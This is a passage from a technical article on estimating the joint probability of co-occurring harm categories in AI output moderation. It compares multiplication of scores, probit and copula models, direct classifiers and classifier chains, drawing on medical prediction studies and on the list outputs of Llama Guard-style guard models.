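The errors εₖ are normally distributed with variance 1, so the per-category risk is Φ(aₖ + wₖ·z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Correlated errors make the categories dependent. In the running example, each hidden number has a mean of −0.84, so it is above 0 with probability 0.20. If the errors have a correlation of about 0.75, both numbers are above 0 with probability 0.12.

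Unlike ρ, this hidden correlation can take any value from −1 to 1 whatever the per-category risks are, so the model is also convenient for simulations. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) uses such hidden variables to generate labels with any chosen amount of dependence, because each label's own probability still has a simple formula.

The hidden correlation differs from the correlation between the labels. Park and Read show that when the risks change, the two generally can't both stay constant. Suppose the label covariance is 0.09 and one risk is 0.50. The hidden correlation is then 0.62 if the other risk is 0.30, but 0.54 if it is 0.50. The fitted hidden correlation can therefore differ between two kinds of text even when multiplication is equally far off for both, so the error should be measured by comparing the joint risks with the products.

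For two categories, standard software computes the joint risk directly. For three or more, the probability of a full label set is an integral with no closed form. Chen, Xue and Gomes (2018), in *End-to-End Learning for the Deep Multivariate Probit Model*, estimate it by splitting each error into two parts, one correlated across labels and the other independent. The labels are independent given the correlated part, so the method multiplies their probabilities for each draw of that part and averages the products over many draws. If the labels are conditionally independent, one draw gives the exact answer, but in the worst case the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of labels.

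Chen and colleagues replaced the linear part of the model with a neural network and applied it to bird sightings, satellite images and web photographs. They fit a single correlation matrix for all inputs. For harm categories, this would mean that the hidden numbers for hate and violence are as strongly correlated in song lyrics as in threats.

### Joining existing scores with a copula

All the models so far need the text vectors, which an operator who buys scores from a moderation service usually can't access. A copula, a function that turns separate probabilities into a joint one, needs only the scores and some labelled texts. For multi-label problems, Dembczyński and colleagues suggested in 2012 estimating each label's probability separately, then fitting a copula to combine the estimates.

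The normal copula uses the same calculation as the probit model but takes the per-category risks from the existing classifier. The operator would apply it to one pair of harms as follows.

1. Recalibrate both scores on labelled texts, so that they are probabilities. Severity levels like those from Amazon Bedrock need converting first.
2. Convert each score p to Φ⁻¹(p), the mean of its hidden variable. A score of 0.20 becomes −0.84.
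3. On other labelled texts, find the single correlation that makes the observed pairs of labels most likely.
4. For a new text, calculate the probability that both hidden variables are above 0.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) applies a normal copula to the mistakes of several language models and gives a procedure for more than two events. The procedure estimates the correlation for each pair separately and assembles the results into a matrix. Separate estimates can be inconsistent, which gives the matrix negative eigenvalues. The procedure replaces any negative eigenvalues with a small positive number, then rescales the diagonal to 1. For 14 categories, the matrix would have 91 distinct correlations.

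That procedure uses one error rate per language model for the whole dataset, but in moderation the hidden means must come from each text's own scores. If an operator used the overall rates of hate and violence in step 3, the fitted correlation would measure overall dependence. Applying that correlation to the scores of individual texts would double-count the association that the scores already explain.

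Dembczyński and colleagues warn that such methods typically assume one form for the dependence, usually the normal one, and use it for every input. The form matters most for texts unlike those that determine the fit. The table below compares several forms, each set to reproduce the joint risk of 0.12 in the running example. The other rows apply the same settings to texts with lower risks. The Clayton copula, a common alternative, has the formula (p₁^−θ + p₂^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ), here with θ = 1.21. The last column applies to both the pairwise Bernoulli model and a two-link linear chain.

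| Risks of hate and violence | Multiplication | Correlation of 0.50, capped | Clayton copula | Normal copula or probit | Odds ratio of 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.20 and 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

When both risks are 0.02, the estimates differ by a factor of about three. All of them are far above the product, so any of them would improve on it if the dependence persists at low risks. But an operator whose threshold is 0.005 would get different decisions from different forms, and would need labelled texts with scores in that range to choose between them. Pate, Sperrin and colleagues (2023), in *Developing prediction models to estimate the risk of two survival outcomes*, found in medical simulations that a copula's accuracy depended heavily on whether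 its form matched the data.

Park and Read test for dependence with a logistic regression that adds a constant to logit(p₁p₂). The same regression could also correct existing scores. It is simpler than a copula, but its results can fall outside the bounds. With the constant from the running example, risks of 0.99 and 0.01 give a joint risk of 0.03, three times the maximum possible value of 0.01.

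### Why stacked regression still multiplies

Stacked regression uses the scores for all the categories to predict each one. In the version Martin and colleagues describe, the first stage fits a separate model for each outcome. The second stage fits a new model for each outcome, using the original predictors and all the first-stage scores, expressed as log-odds. A penalty shrinks unhelpful weights towards zero.

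Stacking can improve the individual scores. Suppose a training set has 5,000 hateful texts but only 300 violent ones. The hate classifier may have learned to recognise coded phrases that also appear in threats, while the violence classifier had too few examples to learn them. Giving the hate score to the second-stage violence model lets it use what the hate classifier learned. Dembczyński and colleagues say that stacking exploits overall dependence, not conditional dependence, and interpret it as a way of regularising the separate classifiers.

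The joint risk is still the product of the second-stage scores, which is 0.04 in the running example. The second stage learns from hate scores rather than true hate labels. Like nested stacking, it therefore can't learn how often violence accompanies hate among texts the classifier can't tell apart.

A more powerful model for each category still treats the labels as conditionally independent. *Generalized Engression Models* compares its joint model with two baselines that make this assumption, one using a linear model per label and the other a neural network. Stacking is worth considering for rare harms whose own scores are poor. An operator could then fit a copula to the improved scores.

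### Training on the event itself

The simplest rival to all these models is one classifier trained directly on the event that triggers the action. The operator marks each training text "yes" if it is both hateful and violent, or if it has any harm at all, and "no" otherwise. A logistic regression on the text vector then estimates

P(event | z) = σ(a + w·z).

A binary model trained directly on the event of interest has 769 parameters, whether that event is a pair of harms or at least one of 14 harms. It makes no assumption about dependence between harms, because the training labels already reflect how they combine. It requires no label order, sum over label sets or correlation estimate, and the usual tools for calibration and threshold setting work unchanged.

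Labels for the any-harm risk are also easier to get. A dataset marked only "safe" or "unsafe" can train this classifier, but not a chain. Data that label each text with one main harm, like GLiGuard's, also work, because one known harm is enough to mark a text as harmful, even if labels for other categories are missing.

Pate and colleagues recommend the direct method for predicting that two medical events will both occur, mainly because it was among the methods least sensitive to wrong assumptions about the data. They also found that it overfitted small samples. The method counts a patient with only one of the two events as a negative, which discards information that separate models would use. If the pair is rare, there may be far too few positives to train on.

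A linear model can also fit a combined event poorly even when it fits each harm well. Suppose hate and violence are conditionally independent given a feature x, and each has probability σ(x). The probability of both is then σ(x)². Its log-odds rise by about 2 per unit of x when x is very low but by only about 1 when x is very high, whereas a logistic regression that is linear in x has a constant slope. A similar problem arises with any-harm classifiers, because one set of weights has to cover texts as different as weapon instructions and encouragement of self-harm. A small hidden layer helps with both problems if there is enough data to train it.

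#### Contradictions with the category scores

A direct classifier produces a single score, which may be inconsistent with the category scores shown beside it. For example, an any-harm score of 0.30 and a hate score of 0.45 can't both be probabilities for the same output, because hate is one of the harms that the any-harm score covers.

LionGuard 2 provides evidence of this on safety data. Tan and colleagues kept OpenAI's text embeddings frozen and trained six category outputs together with a separate safe/unsafe output. Across five datasets, the safe/unsafe output disagreed with the category outputs on about 4% of examples. Using the highest category score would remove the mismatch, but they kept the direct output because it consistently raised overall F1 and because many developers need only a single safe/unsafe flag. This supports direct training for classification, but doesn't show whether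 the direct score is a calibrated estimate of the risk of any harm.

If a contradiction would cause trouble, the operator can move the direct score to the nearest value that the Fréchet bounds allow, which here is 0.45. This makes the scores consistent, but the error may have been in the hate score.

#### Asking a guard model about the pair

Some guard models can score a new event without new training. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a model with 3 billion parameters that takes a text and a yes-or-no question and returns one score between 0 and 1. An operator could ask it whether a reply contains both hate speech and a threat of violence. Some of its training questions are narrow, such as whether the content promotes violence towards children. Under one question for texts paired with images, the pair is unsafe if either part is.

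The published results don't measure how well this works for two harms at once. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3% on a test of detailed policies, but that test was designed so that each text belongs to exactly one of its most specific categories. Training also duplicates positive examples to balance the classes, which tends to push the scores above the true frequencies, so an operator who wants a probability should recalibrate the scores. Each question needs its own pass through the model, and nothing forces the answers about hate, violence and both together to be consistent.

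The case for direct training weakens as the number of events grows. Separate linear classifiers for all 91 pairs of 14 categories would have 69,979 parameters, more than six times as many as a chain, and could still give inconsistent estimates. An operator with one or two fixed thresholds should try a direct classifier first. A joint model is the better choice if the combinations of interest may change, if a pair of harms is too rare to train a classifier on directly, or if the losses depend on which harms occur together.

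### Matching the model to the need

The parameter counts below assume a text vector of 768 numbers and linear models, and leave out recalibration.

| Need | Suitable model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Any-harm risk only | Direct classifier | 769 |
| Joint risk of one pair with many examples | Direct classifier | 769 |
| Joint risk of one pair with few examples | Two-link chain or probit model | 1,539 |
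| All four outcomes for one pair, with dependence that varies between texts | Multinomial model | 2,307 |
| One pair, from a classifier that can't be retrained | Copula | 1 |
| Many pairs among 14 categories, from such a classifier | Normal copula with a correlation matrix | 91 |
| Any combination of 14 categories | Chain or pairwise Bernoulli model | 10,857 |
| Better scores for single categories, without a joint risk | Stacked regression on the 14 scores | 210 |

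## How joint models compare with multiplication in experiments

The most direct comparison of joint models with multiplication comes from medicine. In their 2020 paper on clinical prediction, Martin and colleagues simulated patients who could have two outcomes, fitted six models to the same data and compared the predicted risks with the true ones. Two of the models, separate logistic regressions and stacked regression, multiply the predicted risks of the two outcomes to get the joint risk. The other four allow for dependence between the outcomes: a probabilistic classifier chain, multinomial logistic regression, multivariate logistic regression and a probit model. Because there were only two outcomes, the researchers could fit the chain in both orders and average the results.

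### How far multiplication falls short

Martin and colleagues simulated 5,000 patients for training and 10,000 for testing in each run, with 100 runs at each of five levels of dependence between outcomes A and B. Each patient had two independently generated measurements. One affected only outcome A, which occurred in 29% of patients, and the other affected only outcome B, which occurred in 23%. The outcomes were made dependent through correlated hidden variables, like those in a probit model. Raising this correlation made A and B occur together more often but didn't change each patient's separate risks of A and B.

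| Hidden correlation | Correlation between outcomes | Both outcomes | At least one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 6.5% | 44.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 8.6% | 42.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 11.0% | 40.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.37 | 13.6% | 38.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 16.1% | 35.5% |

Multiplication uses only the separate risks, so its average predictions stay close to the top row however strong the dependence is. At the highest level of dependence, the two outcomes occurred together about 2.5 times as often as multiplication predicts, and multiplication overestimates the risk of at least one outcome by about nine percentage points.

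Martin and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. Calibration-in-the-large is 0 when the predictions are right on average and positive when they are too low. The calibration slope is 1 when the predictions are spread out correctly and below 1 when the high and low predictions are too extreme. As dependence between the outcomes grew, separate regressions and stacked regression failed on both measures for the joint risk.

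The normal copula example from the previous section shows why the slope falls. When the risks of hate and violence drop from 0.20 each to 0.02 each, their product drops a hundredfold, from 0.04 to 0.0004. The joint risk under the copula drops only about seventeenfold, from 0.12 to 0.007. Multiplication therefore underestimates the joint risk by a factor of 3 for the higher-risk text and about 17 for the lower-risk one, so no single correction factor would fix both.

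The chain, the multinomial model and the probit model stayed close to the ideal values at every level of dependence. The simulation favoured the probit model because the data came from the kind of hidden variables that model assumes. The chain and the multinomial model did about as well without that advantage. Multivariate logistic regression did worse. Once the hidden correlation exceeded 0.50, it gave poor estimates of the risk of B without A, because the separate risks limit how much dependence its formula can express.

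Martin and colleagues repeated the simulation with rarer outcomes, at rates of 6% and 5%, and got similar results. These rates are closer to those of harm categories, though many harms are rarer still.

#### Intensive-care patients

The same six models were also tested on real data from 24,459 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. After a patient's first 24 hours, each model predicted whether the patient would develop acute kidney injury within the next two days and whether the stay would last at least five days. Kidney injury occurred in 16.1% of admissions, a long stay in 20.3% and both in 4.46%. The correlation between the outcomes was only 0.08.

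Multiplication was measurably wrong even with this weak correlation. In the 30% of admissions held out for testing, its calibration-in-the-large for both outcomes together was 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.35). On the scale that Martin and colleagues used, the odds of having both outcomes rather than neither were about 26% higher than multiplication predicted. The calibration slope was 0.94, and its interval included 1. All four models that allow for dependence were well calibrated, including multivariate logistic regression, which had failed only under much stronger dependence.

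#### Two diseases over ten years

Pate and colleagues found the same error when predicting whether two events would both happen within ten years. They compared multiplication with a model trained directly on the combined event and with several joint models, but not with a classifier chain. They simulated 78 scenarios, with 1,000 training datasets in each. In the scenarios with dependence, the true joint risk was 20% or 50% higher on average than the product of the separate risks. Multiplication was the worst method in those scenarios, although it was well calibrated in the scenarios without dependence.

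Pate and colleagues tested the methods on real patients, using UK general practice records to predict whether people over 65 would develop both cardiovascular disease and type 2 diabetes. They drew 100,000 people for training and another 100,000 for testing. Multiplication again often gave risks that were too low, even though the models included eight major risk factors that a modeller might expect to explain why the two diseases occur together. A good safety classifier could likewise leave some dependence between harms unexplained, but measuring how much would require a test on safety data.

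The simulations also show how much data the directly trained model needs. In one group of scenarios, each event had a risk of 10% and about 1.5% of people had both. A training set of 1,000 people then contained about 15 people with both events, and the model overfitted. Its predictions were too low for people at low risk and too high for those at high risk, although the training set was larger than the minimum of 896 calculated with a standard formula for a similar scenario. With 5,000 people, about 75 of whom had both events, the model's average calibration was very good under all six ways of generating the data. When each event had a risk of 30%, 1,000 people were enough.

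Copulas worked better with small samples but depended more on having the right form, as did frailty models, which give each person a hidden factor that affects both events. A multistate model, which estimates how quickly people move from health to one disease and then to both, was the only other method as robust as direct training. Like a classifier chain, it lets the risk of one event depend on whether the other has happened. The multistate model took more than a week to run on the patient data, whereas the direct model, which Pate and colleagues recommend, was quick to fit.

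### Why ranking hardly improves

These results strongly support using joint models when the operator needs a probability, but the support is much weaker when the operator only needs to rank texts by risk.

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In the preprint of the 2020 comparison, Martin and colleagues calculated an AUC for each combination of outcomes and found little difference between the six methods. The chain, the multinomial model and the probit model had slightly higher AUCs at the highest levels of dependence. In the study of two diseases, the equivalent measure for events over time was 0.69 for every method.

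Ignoring dependence has little effect on AUC because the product and the true joint risk usually rise and fall together. A text with high risks of hate and violence ranks high on both, even if its product is far below its joint risk. Dependence changes the order mainly among texts with similar products. For example, a text with risks of 0.20 and 0.20 has a product of 0.04, and so does a text with risks of 0.50 and 0.08. The first text, from the running example, has a joint risk of 0.12, but the second text's joint risk can't exceed 0.08. Most pairs of texts have products that are further apart, so dependence is less likely to change their order.

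The published version of the comparison replaced AUC with the polytomous discrimination index, which tests all the combinations at once. It takes one case from each of the four groups (both outcomes, A only, B only and neither) and measures how often the case from a given group gets the highest predicted probability for that group. Random guessing scores 0.25. On this measure, Martin and colleagues found that the chain, the multinomial model and the probit model increasingly outperformed multiplication as dependence grew. On the intensive-care data, where dependence was weak, all the methods scored about the same.

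One possible explanation is that multiplication can badly misrank cases with one outcome but not the other. In the running example, multiplication gives a probability of 0.16 for hate without violence, but the true value is 0.08. If another text has a hate risk of 0.10 and a violence risk of 0.01, its probability of hate without violence is at least 0.09, and multiplication gives 0.099. Multiplication therefore ranks the running example above this text, when it should be below. This would matter to a team that handles only non-violent hate.

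All six methods estimated the risk of each category equally well. In these simulations, an operator who wanted better separate scores for hate and violence would have gained nothing from using a chain.

#### What this means for a moderation team

A chain would probably add little if a team wants to catch 90% of violent hate. The team can multiply the hate and violence scores, sort a labelled sample by the product, and move the threshold until 90% of the violent hate is above it. Whether the threshold ends up at 0.04 or 0.004, the team doesn't need to know what probability it represents. The same is true if reviewers can read 200 texts a day and always take the 200 with the highest scores.

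The team does need calibrated joint risks if it sets the threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake is, as in the earlier specialist review example.

Staffing forecasts also depend on calibration. At the strongest dependence in the simulation by Martin and colleagues, multiplication would predict about 650 cases with both outcomes among 10,000, but about 1,610 would occur. A team that used the multiplied estimate to plan staffing would have less than half the reviewers it needed.

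A queue that mixes several combinations of harms is harder to rank correctly. A product of 0.04 might correspond to a joint risk of 0.12 for hate and violence but 0.04 for two independent harms. Sorting the whole queue by product would misplace some texts, even if each combination is well ranked. The team could set a separate threshold for each combination, but it would then need enough labelled examples of each.

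A tuned threshold can also go out of date. If a new classifier removes some of the dependence between hate and violence, the same product of scores will correspond to a different joint risk.

### Choosing whole sets of labels

Researchers in general machine learning have tested chains on more labels than the medical studies did, but they have mostly evaluated the labels the chains assign. In 2010, Dembczyński and colleagues tested their probabilistic chain on two artificial datasets and twelve standard ones. All the methods used plain logistic regression, so the differences in results came from how they combined the labels.

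Each artificial dataset had 10,000 cases and three labels. In one, the labels were independent given the input, and the chain got at least one label wrong in 80.9% of cases, compared with 81.1% for separate classifiers. In the other, each label depended strongly on the earlier ones. The table shows the results for this second dataset. Its last row uses the true probabilities, which were known because the data were artificial.

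| Method | Individual labels wrong | Wrongly ordered label pairs per case | Whole label set wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 39.2% | 0.568 | 73.7% |
| Greedy chain | 43.1% | 0.693 | 61.0% |
| Probabilistic chain | 39.2% | 0.568 | 60.5% |
| Best possible | 39.2% | 0.567 | 60.6% |

Separate classifiers were as good as possible at predicting individual labels and ranking them, but much worse at getting the whole set right. The probabilistic chain matched the best possible method on whole sets, and its slight lead is only due to the finite test sample. The greedy chain came close on whole sets but did worse than separate classifiers on the other two measures. These data suited chains because they came from a chain of logistic models, though Dembczyński and colleagues report similar results with other forms of dependence.

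The twelve standard datasets contain images, music, biological data and text, with 5 to 10 labels each. The next table gives each method's average rank across them, where 1 is the best of five. Differences in average rank smaller than 1.84 are not statistically significant.

| Method | Individual labels | Ordering of labels | Whole label set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 3.25 | 2.75 | 4.83 |
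| Greedy chain | 4.79 | 4.83 | 3.54 |
| Probabilistic chain | 3.00 | 3.50 | 2.58 |
| Ten greedy chains | 2.75 | 2.58 | 2.54 |
| Ten probabilistic chains | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.50 |

In predicting individual labels, a single probabilistic chain beat separate classifiers on six datasets and lost on the other six. In predicting whole label sets, it won on eleven of the twelve, but the gain varied widely. On a film dataset with 86,290 cases, the share of wrong label sets fell from 94.6% to 82.4%, while the share of wrong labels stayed at 16.3%. On Reuters news stories, the share of wrong label sets fell only from 28.9% to 28.4%. The average of ten chains did best overall, but some of that advantage comes from averaging, which was not used for the separate classifiers. Dembczyński and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't completely fair.

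None of these measures shows whether the joint probabilities were calibrated, since a chain can predict the right label set even if its probabilities are wrong.

#### Classifier chain networks

In 2024, Touw and van de Velden proposed the classifier chain network, which trains all the links together and passes probabilities along the chain instead of yes-or-no labels. They compared it with other methods on five kinds of simulated data, with 200 training cases, 1,000 test cases and 200 repetitions for each. The table gives the share of predicted label sets that were wrong.

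| Simulated data | Labels | Separate classifiers | Greedy chain | Chain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong links between label probabilities | 3 | 63.1% | 60.6% | 57.0% |
| Weak links | 3 | 36.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Models given the labels in reverse order | 6 | 89.2% | 89.6% | 87.4% |
| Later labels depend on actual earlier labels | 6 | 92.2% | 67.7% | 74.5% |
| More labels | 9 | 95.4% | 94.8% | 93.4% |

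The network matched or beat the other two methods on four of the five, but this is not evidence that it estimates joint risks better. In those four, the simulation computed every label's probability from the input before drawing any labels. The labels were therefore conditionally independent given the input, so multiplying the true per-category risks would have given the right joint risk. Separate logistic regressions did poorly in the top row because some of the probabilities rise and fall as the input increases, and a logistic curve can't fit that pattern. The network can, so it estimates the separate risks better.

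Only the fourth row has real conditional dependence, and there the greedy chain got the whole set of labels right in 32.3% of cases, compared with 7.8% for separate classifiers. But its probabilities for individual labels were worse, with an average log-likelihood of −0.629 per label against −0.618. This is expected, because a greedy chain computes its later outputs as if its earlier guesses were right.

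The network gives only one probability per label, and each depends on the input alone. To estimate a joint risk, an operator would have to multiply these probabilities, as with separate classifiers.

### Chains on moderation labels

Hate speech and toxic comments written by people are the closest well-studied subject to harmful AI output. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* covers 24 papers, found in a spring 2024 search, that propose models for hate speech in English. Its table lists no classifier chains. Eighteen of the papers use a single model with one output per label, seven use separate classifiers, and four treat each combination of labels as a class (some try more than one approach).

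The same table lists no measure of calibration. The papers report F1, accuracy, AUC and similar scores, and four of them report how often the whole label set is right. Even the models with one class per label combination, which could produce joint probabilities, were judged only on the labels they assigned.

*HierSentNet* (2024) tests something closer to a classifier chain. It uses a dataset of tweets labeled at three levels: whether a tweet is offensive, whether an offensive tweet has a target, and what kind of target it is. A series of classifiers that followed these levels raised the F1 score for offensiveness from 72.8 to 74.2. It didn't improve the score for sorting tweets into all five resulting classes, and the gain for offensiveness disappeared once the model also used sentiment scores. The labels are nested, so the experiment doesn't test two harms that can each occur without the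 other, and the paper reports only F1.

A limited literature search found no study that applied a probabilistic classifier chain to moderation labels, and none that tested whether any method gives calibrated joint risks on AI output-safety data. Such work may exist, but for now the case for chains in output safety rests on probability theory and experiments in other fields.

### From two clinical outcomes to a dozen rare harms

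The direction of the error follows from the definition of dependence, so it carries over from patient data to chatbot replies. The ranking results probably carry over too for a single pair of harms, since the product and the joint risk will still tend to rise together.

The error sizes in the simulation by Martin and colleagues don't apply to safety data. In the simulation, the measurements that affected A and B were unrelated, so all the correlation between the outcomes was conditional dependence. Correlations in safety data also include a part that causes no error when scores are multiplied. The simulation's table therefore can't be used to estimate the error from multiplying scores for discrimination and hate speech in BeaverTails, which have a correlation of 0.408.

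The experiments also don't show whether a chain of 14 links gives calibrated joint risks. The two medical studies measured calibration, but only for two outcomes. The 2010 benchmarks had up to ten labels, but measured only which labels the models chose and how they ranked them. A chain for two outcomes has a single label weight and only two possible orders, so Martin and colleagues could average over all the orders. Fourteen categories have too many orders for that.

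Rarity is likely to be a bigger obstacle. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) describes a widely used set of Wikipedia comments with six toxicity labels and an average of 0.2 labels per comment, so each label applies to about 3% of comments on average. If two labels with that frequency were independent, about six in 5,000 comments would have both. The main simulation by Martin and colleagues had about 325 cases with both labels in each training set, even when the labels were independent.

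The simulated models also had only two input variables, whereas a text encoder may produce 768. The direct model in the study by Pate and colleagues did well with about 75 combined cases, but that result is weak evidence of how a model with hundreds of weights would perform. If a combination occurs in one text per thousand, an operator would have to label about 75,000 randomly chosen texts to find 75 examples. Martin and colleagues list overfitting in smaller samples as a question for further research.

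Harm labels are more subjective than the intensive-care outcomes. Martin and colleagues defined kidney injury by a rise in a blood measurement and a long stay by the number of days, so differences in annotator strictness could not affect their results. Both simulations drew their test and training cases from the same source, and the intensive-care test used patients from a single hospital. By contrast, users trying to evade a safety filter keep changing what they write, which could change the dependence between harms as well as the separate risks.

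The gains in choosing whole label sets may shrink on real traffic. Dembczyński and colleagues removed cases with no labels from their benchmark datasets, but most texts that a moderation system sees are harmless. On those texts, a chain will usually choose the same labels as separate classifiers. A benchmark of mostly harmless texts could therefore show almost no benefit from a chain, even if the chain's joint risks were much more accurate on the few texts where they affect a decision.

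## Guard models that write harm categories as text

Some guard models are language models that write a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of the harm categories that the text violates. They have the structure of a classifier chain because they compute the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) from the text they are checking and everything they have written so far. The probability of a complete answer is the product of these conditional probabilities, so the model can represent any dependence between categories. Whether an operator can treat these probabilities as risks depends on the training data and on how the operator extracts them.

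### Which guards write a list

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the format with a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. The prompt contains numbered categories and a conversation. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", and if it writes "unsafe", it lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line. The probability of the first token is the overall score.

Later versions of Llama Guard keep this format. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the model card for the third version, describes the same list of violated categories, now drawn from 14. Llama Guard 4 also reads images, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies a comma-separated list for it, with "S1,S2" as a sample answer. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* describes a guard model that puts a similar list in a JSON field called "Safety Categories".

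Other guard models, such as ShieldGemma, write a single "Yes" or "No" for the policy in the prompt instead of a list of categories. Checking four categories therefore takes four prompts, and each gives a separate score that doesn't show how the categories vary together.

### The probability of a list

Llama Guard 4 uses the code S1 for violent crimes and S9 for indiscriminate weapons, such as nerve gas. A reply that helps someone plan a gas attack belongs to both categories. Suppose that for a borderline reply the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.40. If it writes "unsafe", the first code is S1 or S9, with probability 0.50 each. After S1, it adds S9 with probability 0.70 and otherwise stops. It always writes codes in numerical order, so it stops after S9.

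| Answer | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| unsafe, S1 | 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30 | 0.06 |
| unsafe, S1,S9 | 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.70 | 0.14 |
| unsafe, S9 | 0.40 × 0.50 | 0.20 |

The joint risk of the two harms is 0.14. The risk is 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.20 for S1 and 0.14 + 0.20 = 0.34 for S9. Multiplying these gives a joint risk of 0.068, about half of 0.14. The risk of any harm is 0.40, the probability of the "unsafe" verdict. Multiplying the probabilities that each harm is absent gives 1 − 0.80 × 0.66 = 0.47 instead.

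The probability that S9 is the first code is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, but the total risk of S9 is higher because S9 can also follow S1. A classifier chain gives a probability for every category in turn, whereas this model writes only the categories that apply. The two are equivalent if the order of the categories is fixed, because a list that begins with S9 then implies that S1 is absent. The corresponding chain would give S1 a probability of 0.20, and S9 a probability of 0.70 if S1 is present and 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 if it is absent.

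### When the numbers can be read as risks

#### The order of the codes

If the model can write a pair in either order, the joint risk is the sum of the probabilities of the two orders. Suppose that after S9 the model in the example adds S1 with probability 0.40 instead of always stopping. The answer "S9,S1" then has probability 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, which raises the joint risk to 0.22, but an operator who scored only "S1,S9" would still get 0.14.

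A list of three categories can be written in six orders, and a list of five in 120. With 14 categories, there are 16,383 possible non-empty lists if the order is always numerical, but about 237 billion if any order is allowed. Meta's sample answer is in numerical order, but the page doesn't state this as a rule, so an operator would have to check a sample of answers and measure how much probability the model assigns to the reverse order.

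#### Tokens and invalid answers

A code can consist of several tokens. *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) explains that a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and that the first token is a usable shortcut only if no two labels share it. In Llama Guard 3 and 4, every code begins with "S", and "S10" to "S14" also begin with "S1". Depending on how the model splits digits into tokens, the operator may have to include the probability that a comma or the end of the answer follows "S1" to distinguish it from those longer codes.

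The model also gives some probability to invalid answers. If it gives 0.38 to "unsafe", 0.57 to "safe" and 0.05 to all other tokens, dividing 0.38 by the valid total of 0.95 gives a verdict risk of 0.40. For lists, the operator can divide the probability of each valid answer by the total for all valid answers. A list that repeats a code also counts as invalid.

All this requires access to the model's token probabilities, including those for answers it didn't generate. Anyone who runs an open-weight guard can get them by feeding in each candidate list and recording the probability of every token, but a hosted service may return only the text. *TWGuard* (2026), which fine-tunes a guard for a local linguistic context, recovers a score from the first token alone, as is usual, and this is enough to estimate the risk of any harm but not the joint risk of two.

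#### Training on one category per text

The format allows a text to have several categories, but the dataset for the first Llama Guard apparently contains no such texts. Inan and colleagues report how many prompts are safe and how many fall into each of six harm categories. These seven counts add up to 13,997, exactly the number of prompts in the dataset, and the counts for replies also match the number of replies. The sums would normally be higher if a text could have two categories.

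A model trained on such data learns to stop after one code. In the example, the 0.14 probability of "S1,S9" would move to the two single-code answers, and the joint risk would appear to be almost 0. The any-harm risk would still be 0.40.

One of the training techniques makes the problem worse. To teach the model to consider only the categories in its prompt, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the violated category from the prompt and changed the answer to "safe". Suppose an annotator labeled instructions for a nerve-gas attack only as "Violence & Hate". Removing that category while keeping "Guns & Illegal Weapons" in the prompt trains the model to treat the instructions as safe under the weapons policy.

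Llama Guard 3's developers started from the English data used for the first version and added human-written and synthetic data. The model card doesn't give the number of training texts with several categories. An operator can run the guard on texts that people have labelled with two harms and check how often it stops after writing one category.

#### Asking about two categories at a time

Llama Guard can also give a joint risk without writing any codes. Inan and colleagues obtain a score for a single category by putting only that category in the prompt and reading the probability of "unsafe". An operator could do this for S1, for S9, and then for a prompt that contains both. In the example, the three scores would be 0.20, 0.34 and 0.40, and the joint risk is

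P(S1 and S9) = 0.20 + 0.34 − 0.40 = 0.14.

This method avoids the problem of order and needs only three first tokens, but it goes beyond what Inan and colleagues tested. It is also sensitive to errors. If each score is off by 0.05, the joint risk can be off by 0.15, which is more than its true value. The method also doesn't solve the problem of single-category training data. If a model has learned that every text has only one harm, its first two scores will add up to the third, and the estimated joint risk will be zero.

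### Why one generated list is not a distribution

Most software that uses these guards uses only the written answer, not the probabilities. In the example, a guard that writes its most likely token at each step outputs "safe", which doesn't show the 0.14 risk of the two harms together.

An answer with two codes can be just as misleading. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "unsafe", then 0.60 to S1 as the first code, then 0.70 to S9 as the second. It outputs "S1,S9", though the probability of that answer is only 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.25. This procedure is equivalent to a greedy chain and loses the same information.

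Sampling many answers recovers the distribution as long as the operator leaves the sampling temperature at 1. Lower temperatures, which many applications use to make answers more consistent, favour the more likely token. At a temperature of 0.5, the verdict "unsafe" would appear in 31% of samples instead of 40%.

### Calibration of the verdict

The verdict's probability is a factor in the probability of every list, so any error in it affects every joint risk. If the true any-harm risk in the example were 0.30 instead of 0.40, the joint risk estimate of 0.14 would be too high even if the probabilities of the codes were perfect. The correct value would be 0.105.

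Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on 12 public datasets. They normalized each guard's raw scores for its verdict words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", to sum to 1. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sorted the predictions into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between the confidence in each bin and the share of correct verdicts. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

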